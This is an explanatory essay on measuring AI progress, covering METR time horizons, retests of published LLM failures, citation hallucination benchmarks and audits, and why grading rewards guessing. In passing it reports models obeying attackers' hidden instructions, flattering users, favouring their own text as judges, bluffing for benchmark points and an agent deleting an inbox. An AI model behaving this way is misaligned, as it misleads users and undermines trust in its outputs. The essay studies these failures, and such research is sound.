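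*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the January data: exponential growth in the horizon, two kinds of accelerating growth, and an S-curve. All four fit about equally well, but they give different forecasts for when a model will have a 50% horizon of one month of human work. The exponential reaches it in September 2028 on average and the accelerating curves in November 2027 and January 2028, while the S-curve almost never does. A METR researcher replied that the models from before 2023 would probably favour the exponential or something slightly faster. When the author added those models, the fits were still too close to tell apart.

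### The same progress on other scales

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend a seven-month doubling time and foresee AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". They add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. A more basic problem is that the 5,000 figure refers to the length of software tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and it isn't clear what being 5,000 times more capable would mean.

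Whether improvement looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. A model's horizon is 2^(α/β), so if its ability (α) grows linearly, its horizon grows exponentially. With the slope (β) of 0.41 calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of four months, the horizon becomes eight times as long in a year. The same improvement makes the odds of success on any given task 3.4 times as high, so a model that failed a task 20% of the time would fail it about 7% of the time a year later.

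*How to game the METR plot*, another online critique, goes further and claims that METR's formula produces the exponential almost automatically, because each extra task a model solves multiplies its horizon. The formula does have this effect, but growth is exponential over time only if models solve extra tasks at a steady pace, which the formula doesn't guarantee. AI companies could take twice as long over the next task as over the last.

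The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the additive scale. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it uses item-response theory, as their own second model does, to combine many benchmarks into one score, without tying that score to human time. Since 2024, the best score has risen by roughly the same number of points each year. This is consistent with METR's exponential, because an exponential horizon requires steady gains in ability. But the index can't show that one model is twice as capable as another, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because its zero point is arbitrary.

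Scores with a maximum can't grow exponentially for long. Suppose a model's error rate on a benchmark halves every year, starting at 40%. The score goes from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%, so the yearly gain shrinks from 20 points to 10 and then 5, even though errors are falling exponentially. Eventually the benchmark saturates, meaning the best models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Rapid saturation shows that models improved quickly on those questions, but once scores level off near the maximum, the benchmark can't show whether models are still improving.

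Even when progress is measured by time horizon, the rate depends on the tasks used and on how the horizon is defined. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. Part of the reason was that SWE-bench's annotators had estimated times for people who knew the code, and their estimates were especially low for the easiest repairs. This made the weaker models' horizons too short and overstated the growth since then. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to estimate the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. That length doubled every 1.9 months, or grew 80-fold per year, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period, or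 grew 3.4-fold per year.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking skill are a useful check on METR's results because they use different tasks and require 80% success. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and the institute said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster one. These results support METR's finding that progress has sped up. But the institute's longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, so its tests, like METR's, can no longer show where the best models start to fail.

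The leading model also changes more often than it used to. Ge and colleagues list the release dates of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art. Five appeared between February 2019 and November 2023, and the other ten between May 2024 and November 2025, about one every two months. In eight of the nine changes among those ten, the lead passed to a different company. Frequent changes are weak evidence of exponential growth, since more companies releasing smaller updates would also produce them. But they mean that someone who spends three months learning how one model behaves may by then be working with its successor.

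### Why forecasters disagree

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* extrapolated its trend to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Its central estimate was mid-2029, but 2027 would be more likely if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week, if that figure holds up, is two doublings short of a month. Two doublings would take eight months at the recent rate and fourteen at the old one, so either rate now gives a date in 2027.

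Such forecasts can be roughly right even if the measurements are far off. If every measured horizon is ten times too long, the predicted milestone arrives 3.3 doublings late, which is about 13 months at the recent rate. The doubling rate is much harder to predict. METR's researchers expected training for agent work, and eventually the automation of AI research, to shorten the doubling time. They thought limits on growth in computing power might lengthen it, although better algorithms could partly offset this. They attributed most of their uncertainty to such changes in the rate and to the gap between test tasks and real work, and their error bars include neither.

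Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary much more. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. Prediction markets, and models based on computing power, put it in the 2030s. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Adoption explains some of the gap between those two dates, since a machine may be able to do a job long before employers buy it.

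The slow forecasts deserve weight because they allow for obstacles that benchmarks don't include. But the survey took place in 2023, when the best model on METR's chart had a horizon of about four minutes. Its median date for machines that outperform people was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Company leaders have an incentive to impress investors with their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues found that different definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

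The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. This is a fair reading of the evidence on long-run growth. The evidence for the next year or so is better, and it favours continued rapid gains on software tasks with checkable answers.

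The trend in horizons can be used to forecast how often a model will fail, but not what share of the failures users will catch. In the earlier example, a year of progress cuts failures on a task from 20% to about 7%. If a user catches 80% of the failures at the start, 4% of outputs are wrong and go undetected. After the year, that share will be lower only if the user still catches more than about 41% of the failures.

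## Which known failures newer models lose, and what replaces them

A falling failure rate helps users less than it seems to if the failures that disappear are the ones users were already catching. Queen and Zou, both at Stanford University, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, to examine which failures newer models lose. They published their results on 2 November 2026 in *The shelf life of LLM findings*.

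### Fifty published findings, tested again

The 50 findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. Their subjects include flattery, cultural bias and the handling of long documents. Queen and Zou tested the findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The set includes small and large models, some commercial and some that anyone can download.

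For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the original set-up on the models and expressed the result as a relative effect size, e, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has gone. They then fitted a trend line for e against model release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains (e ≤ 0.2).

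| Verdict | Findings | Share | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Trouble with questions that combine two facts, forgetting instructions over several messages, social biases, inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in niche subjects, obeying hidden instructions from attackers |
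| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models favouring their own text when they act as judges, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had stopped holding or become much weaker. UA.News reports that models stopped overcomplicating simple maths problems about six weeks after researchers described this behaviour, but a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

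Newer models still perform much worse when a task is spread over several messages instead of given in one. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that in tests by Philippe Laban and his team, spreading out the task used to reduce performance by 39% and still reduced it by 33% with the newer models. Laban suspects that real losses are larger, because his simulated users never changed their minds halfway through.

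The three findings that got stronger matter for premise three, the claim that the remaining errors are harder to catch, because nobody can see any of them in a single output. If a model miscounts the letters in a word, the wrong number is on the screen. But if it praises an essay because the user said they liked it, the praise looks normal, and the fault shows up only when someone submits the same essay while claiming to dislike it. Similarly, it takes many random numbers to show that a model picks some more often than others, and many comparisons to show that it is biased towards its own writing. Three findings are too few to establish a pattern, but an ordinary user would never notice faults like these.

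Queen and Zou's counts by topic give little support to the idea that training removes faults with a clear right answer and leaves faults of judgement, although their examples point that way. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which is almost the same proportion. Of the ten findings about models as judges and reviewers, three persisted or strengthened, compared with 11 of all 50. That difference would have nearly disappeared if a single finding had gone the other way.

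### What a list of old faults leaves out

Queen and Zou could retest only faults that somebody had already described. A list drawn up in 2025 can get shorter as models improve, but it can't include faults that appear later. A paper about the chatbots of 2023, for example, could hardly have described an agent that deletes its user's inbox. The 44% therefore measures how fast old faults disappear, and the total number of faults could still be rising or falling.

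The verdicts also describe a trend across models, so an expired finding may still be true of the model a particular person uses. And the threshold for expiry is fairly generous. If a paper found that 55% of a model's citations were fake, and the effect is measured as that percentage, the finding expires when the trend line reaches 11%. A lawyer or a doctor would still consider it a problem if a tool invented about one source in nine.

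Reusing the original prompts may also make the newest models look better than they are. Developers read the papers that report these failures, and they can train a model to count the r's in "strawberry" without fixing the general weakness. Some of the decline may also come from how researchers choose which faults to study. They write about the most striking faults in the models available at the time, and some of those faults would have looked milder in almost any other model.

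None of this makes the overall result implausible, but it has not been peer reviewed, as Queen and Zou published it directly on a website. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, thinks this was sensible because the results would probably have been out of date after months of review. He cites an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One* which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) quotes Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, who says new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Anyone who cites a published failure as evidence that AI is unreliable should first check whether current models still have it.

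### From invented sources to misdescribed ones

Invented citations are the best-documented example of a failure that has become less common. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented citations, although some other models still did. Turner interprets Queen and Zou's results as showing that the best models invent almost no citations, or none.

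The decline was uneven and not universal. In the study *GhostCite*, 13 models produced 375,440 citations in computer science. ZDNet Korea, in an article titled "AI agents are ruining academic papers" (translated), reports that the share of fakes ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in the second half of 2025, invented 51%. The two studies used different prompts, so the 55% and 51% figures are not directly comparable. But the GPT-5 result shows that a capable model could still invent half its citations years after the problem became well known.

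In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models for reference errors, which are citations of sources that don't exist, and content errors, which are citations of real sources that don't support the claim. Their results sharply contradict Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who says that LLMs no longer hallucinate, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

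The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, academic research and programming. A second model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming. An AI judge then picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads the full text where it can. It checks whether each reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

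Fan and colleagues deliberately made the questions in HalluHard difficult because models were close to perfect scores on easier tests. GPT-5 with web search had scored 95% on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. Half the research questions in HalluHard come from papers that few people have written about, with 5 to 30 citations each. The error rates are therefore much higher than most users would see with everyday questions, and the comparison between the two kinds of error is more informative than the totals.

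On the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference errors from 38.6% of claims to 7% and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. These figures overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim, so an invented citation usually counts as both errors. Subtracting the reference errors from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source but misdescribe it. The table does this for 1,000 claims, and its last column shows the catch rate of a user who looks up every title but never opens a paper.

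| Model | Wrong claims | Reference errors | Real source, unsupported claim | Catch rate from looking up titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 840 | 386 | 454 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 296 | 70 | 226 | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 753 | 281 | 472 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 526 | 64 | 462 | 12% |

Premise three holds for this user with both models. Search mostly removed the errors that a title search would have caught, so the catch rate fell by about half with Claude and by two-thirds with GPT-5.2. Undetected errors still halved with Claude, from 454 to 226, because the model improved faster than the catch rate fell. They hardly changed with GPT-5.2, where the user would have seen fake references drop from 281 to 64 while almost as many false claims as before got past them.

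The difference between the two models may come from the kinds of sources they cite. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited encyclopaedias much more often, whereas GPT more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved, so a model that cites one has to fill in the details from memory or from a search result. Titles also appear all over the internet, so a model sees them often in training, while a paper's details may appear only in the paper itself.

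In one of the errors in HalluHard, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but said the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's designers required questions whose answers wouldn't change over time. The title, authors and year in the citation were correct and the description was plausible, so only someone who knew the paper or read it would catch the mistake.

### Why content errors take longer to check

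Anyone can check for a reference error in seconds by searching for the title, without knowing the subject. To check for a content error, a reader has to find the full text, locate the relevant passage and understand it well enough to judge whether it supports the claim.

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students do this for ten responses containing just over 120 claims. It took them around ten hours, or about five minutes a claim, mostly because they had to understand the papers first. They still disagreed with each other on 7.5% of the content judgements. The AI judge disagreed with their consensus on 12% of those judgements but only 3% of the references. The difference between 472 and 462 in the table is therefore well within the judge's margin of error, but the halving of Claude's figure is not.

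SAFE, an earlier automatic method, takes a shortcut by reading the short extracts that a search engine displays instead of the whole page. It can therefore reject a true claim because the supporting passage is in a footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. It agreed with the students on 82% of the content judgements, compared with 88% for Fan and colleagues' judge.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation, so an error the user misses at first can later look like an established fact. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about papers and artworks that didn't exist. The models did worse on obscure real ones, which seemed just familiar enough to prompt a guess. A user who tests a chatbot by asking about a made-up paper may therefore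 get a refusal but learn little about how the chatbot handles obscure real papers.

HalluHard's figures are for models from late 2025, and the newest models probably do better. More capable models generally had lower error rates. Without search, the average error rate fell from 72% for GPT-5 to 59% for GPT-5.2. Queen and Zou's results for models up to September 2026 suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. They classed invented citations as expired, but hallucinations in niche subjects only as weakened.

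### Fewer fakes from new models, more fakes in print

The number of invented citations reaching print was still rising in 2025, though it should eventually fall if new models rarely invent them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints (papers posted before peer review).

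Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large databases, then looked in Google Scholar for those they hadn't found. Some genuine references always fail such a search, because the text is garbled or the publication is obscure. They therefore used the share of references that went unmatched before LLMs came into wide use as a baseline, and counted only the excess. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025. Their data ended in August, so the figure assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year. By August, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in social science and law.

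These citations are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with at least one unmatched reference but no more than a tenth of the list rose by 3.6 points. Editors can't solve the problem by rejecting a few obviously bad papers, because most of the fakes appear among genuine references in papers that look respectable.

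A second audit also found that fabricated references are increasing, but it found far fewer of them. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a study in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues, who checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central. They found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51 by the end of 2025 and 57 in the first seven weeks of 2026. With an average of 39 references per paper, the rate for late 2025 is about 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive in August.

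Topaz's team flagged individual references and may have missed many, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess without establishing that any particular reference was fake. Their excess would include genuine works if authors have begun to cite more material that databases don't list. They consider their estimate conservative, but the two teams' results differ twentyfold, so the total of 146,932 deserves much less confidence than the steep rise both audits found from around the middle of 2024.

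### Applying the formula

The number of undetected errors is U = N × r × (1 − c), where N is the number of outputs, r is the error rate, and c is the catch rate. Newer models reduce r, but the number of published fakes can still grow if N rises, if c falls, or if many people don't use the newer models.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass arXiv's moderators, whose job doesn't include checking reference lists. In August 2025, about 3,350 invented citations appeared on the site. If 78.8% got through that month, authors had submitted about 4,250 and moderators had stopped about 900. Journals do no better. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented citations remained. Anybody could catch these errors with a search engine, so even simple errors can get through when nobody checks for them.

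N has grown because more researchers use the technology. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied changes in word frequencies in 1.1 million papers and found that LLM use rose steadily up to September 2024. Zhao and colleagues found more invented citations in the fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained invented citations had published 62% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors, but by 2025 they had caught up in output. So the people least able to recognise a fake reference were producing many more papers than before.

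Older and cheaper models keep the average rate of invented citations high. Suppose, hypothetically, that nine-tenths of AI-written citations come from a model that invents 1% of them, and one-tenth from a model that invents 50%. The average is then 5.9%, and the worse model produces 85% of the fakes. Topaz makes the same point in UA.News' report, saying that fabricated references have probably increased because people use language models more widely, including older ones. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, attributes almost all the fabrications to people who ask general chatbots for references without having them search for sources. If he is right, the way people use a model is partly to blame, and even a fairly recent model would produce fakes.

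Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the 2024 surge came from tools that search the web and assemble citations automatically. These tools appeared after researchers had begun using LLMs to polish their writing in early 2023. Topaz's team attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a paper, but that can't be the whole reason, because preprints appear much sooner and show the same timing. Search tools can increase the number of fake references even though they lower the error rate. In HalluHard, search made Claude's reference errors 5.5 times rarer, so if authors let such a tool supply ten times as many references, the number of fakes would nearly double. Neither audit recorded which tools the authors used, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

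Some fake references have nothing to do with AI. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay points out that people have always created them through typos and careless copying. *GhostCite* examined papers from leading AI and security conferences, and ZDNet Korea reports that about 0.9% of them contained an invalid citation between 2020 and 2024, and 1.6% in 2025. Tay also describes how a fake can get its own database record, because databases create entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. A model that searches the web to check a citation may find such an entry and treat the work as real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries in Google Scholar. As fakes accumulate, even this kind of error, which is the easiest to check, becomes somewhat harder to catch.

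Even so, invented citations could become rare in print within a few years. If everyone used a model that invented one citation in a thousand, at most 0.1% of references would be fake, even if AI supplied every reference and nobody checked. That is less than half the lowest rate Zhao and colleagues found in any of the four archives in August 2025. The timing depends on how quickly people give up their old tools.

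Content errors are a long way from that point, and nobody knows how many are in print. Zhao and colleagues believe they are more common than invented sources, but didn't measure them. An audit would need its own baseline, because people misdescribed their sources long before 2022. At five minutes each, checking 111 million references would take more than nine million hours of skilled work. Only an AI judge could check that many, and the judge used in HalluHard disagreed with people on about one content judgement in eight.

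### A newer model that hallucinated more

OpenAI's o3 was one of the reasoning models behind the rise in hallucinations in the spring of 2025. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated on about a third of the questions, roughly twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. It also gave more correct answers. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, cites another OpenAI test, in which the testers deleted images and o3 still answered questions about them 86.7% of the time.

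Results from later models don't support the earlier worry that reasoning itself caused hallucinations. OpenAI reported a large improvement with GPT-5 in August 2025, and in HalluHard the thinking version of GPT-5 had an average error rate of 65%, compared with 72% for the ordinary version. GPT-5.2 then did better than GPT-5 in all four subjects. But more reasoning doesn't always help. DeepSeek's reasoning model was no better than its ordinary one, and models that reasoned for longer tended to write longer answers with more claims, and so more chances to be wrong.

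Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at UC Irvine, was less impressed than OpenAI. In the university's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025), he described the company's progress that September as small steps in the right direction and complained that GPT still didn't say "I don't know" often enough.

On a different kind of test, o3 no longer looks like a step backwards. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against small artificial worlds in which the testers know every fact. On its hardest grid-based tasks, o3 hallucinated 15.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. These tasks were selected because at least five models did badly on them, and the differences between the leading models are small. PersonQA tests what a model remembers about real people, which is of no use in an artificial world,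 so a model that guesses too readily about people can still do well here. But GPT-5.5 came out about a year after o3 and did no better on these tasks.

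## Why better models still make mistakes

Better models still make mistakes for several reasons, and greater capability doesn't weaken all of them. Training rewards models for guessing, and small errors add up over long tasks. A model that can do a task may still fail it on the next attempt. People also give better models harder work.

### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season. The researchers trace such errors to the two stages in which companies train language models.

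In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the patterns in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that this text contains no errors, and prove that the resulting "base model" will produce some anyway. Their proof connects writing statements with the simpler job of sorting statements into valid and false. Take a mix of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible falsehoods. The model can sort this mix if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If this method mislabels a share m of the mix, the share of false statements the model produces when it writes is

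err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could get a better training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

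Suppose the text never mentions a person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the method labels them all false. It is wrong about the valid half of the mix, so m is one half. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is about the rate expected from random guessing.

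Models can learn spelling and grammar from examples because these follow patterns, but birthdays don't, so a more capable model can't guess them any better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between one-off details and recurring patterns in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*.

To estimate how many facts a model has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. The share of training examples that appear exactly once, s, therefore estimates the chance that the next question will be about something new. For questions with |E| wrong answers each and N training examples, they prove that, with at least 99% probability,

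err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays and a billion examples, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point. So if 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. The bound doesn't depend on model size. More text helps only if it repeats the rare facts, and new text also adds new people who appear only once. This fits Queen and Zou's finding that hallucinations in niche subjects have lessened but not disappeared.

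Other errors disappear with a better model. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gives the correct answer, 1.

The theory's definition of a false statement has improved since Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under the earlier definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from false ones but treats all false ones as equally bad.

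The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but might still have scored "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

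They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure of its answer can then expect

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points,

so it does better to abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score is +0.2, and at exactly 75% it is zero. Under ordinary grading, the 60% guess would have been worth 0.6 points on average and the abstention nothing.

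OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter article about the research, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The last column applies the 75% rule to these results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, ordinary grading | Points with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |

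o4-mini scores slightly higher under ordinary grading, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model made fewer errors only because it abstained more often, not because it answered more questions correctly. It still got 26 of the 48 questions it attempted wrong, and a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten both models under the penalty rule. Neither model was told about that rule, and both might have abstained more often if they had been.

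Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, saying this is true only of base models. A program that answered only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would be much less useful than a chatbot, so developers have to decide how many unanswered questions their users will tolerate. Web search reduces the number of facts a model has to guess, but when the search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

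Abstaining also works only if the model's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination and measure it separately from calibration. A model that completes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from its reports which 30% went wrong. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, but not on GAIA, a more open-ended test that includes web browsing and file handling, where some of the newest models got worse. Better grading could therefore stop models from bluffing when their confidence is low, but it can't by itself prevent the errors they make with high confidence.

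### Small slips over long tasks

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks. If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Making slips ten times rarer allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

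In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested how errors build up when someone leaves a document to a model. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy and crystallography, and wrote pairs of editing instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers didn't need an answer key. They wrote a program for each field to compare the result with the original. The recipe program ignores a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg of butter but heavily penalises a change to 800 g.

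Each test chained ten such round trips, or 20 interactions. By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 models was 50%. If the three leading models corrupted the same proportion of the remaining content at each interaction, that proportion was about 1.4% (1 − 0.75^(1/20)). A user might well accept that loss in a single edit without realising how it adds up.

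The losses were very uneven, though. According to the paper, the three models lost about 2.5% per interaction at the start and 0.4% at the end. Individual runs were even more uneven. A model would return the document almost perfectly several times, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one round trip. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss and occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's. Stronger models had these large drops later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

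This pattern makes spot checks unreliable. If one of the ten round trips goes badly wrong and the user inspects two at random, the chance of picking the bad one is 20%. In real work, the user also can't find errors just by comparing the final document with the original, because the document is supposed to change. The type of damage also differs, with weaker models mostly deleting content and leading ones mostly leaving it in place but introducing errors.

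One objection to the compounding argument is that people often make mistakes and still finish long projects because they notice and fix them. Models can do this too. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate over 100 steps is about 90% instead of 37%.

METR's data also suggest that it is wrong to assume a constant risk of failure at every step. If Claude Opus 4.5 had the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, its 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant risk implies a success rate of 6%, while METR's fitted curve gives about 31%. The compounding formula overestimates success on short tasks, some of which the model can't do, and underestimates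 it on long ones.

An agent has to detect an error before it can correct it. Agents can check code by running it, and Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models (17 of 19) preserved their documents. Nobody has a ready-made test for whether a merged family tree is still correct, and Laban and colleagues had to write their own tests for every field. When they gave four models tools to read and write files and run code, all four did worse, and GPT-5.4's final score dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%. Their set-up was basic, and a better one might reverse that result. Even when an agent detects an error, it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

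The share of content preserved on this test rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, and the tested versions of those models are only sixteen months apart. Models released since then may do better still, so the 25% loss is a poor guide to the newest systems. The uneven pattern of losses may last longer, because both weak and strong models showed it.

### Different answers to the same question

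A model can also fail on a task it has already done correctly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into those a model repeats and those that vary from one attempt to the next. They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half also has an average squared error of 100, but all of it comes from variance because its average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first model's incoherence is 0 and the second's is 1.

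The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. For software repairs, they recorded which of the program's tests each attempt passed.

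Hägele and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that incoherence rises with task length. On questions that took more reasoning or more actions, variance made up a larger share of the error. Those questions were also harder, which could have explained the result, so the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were still clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate.

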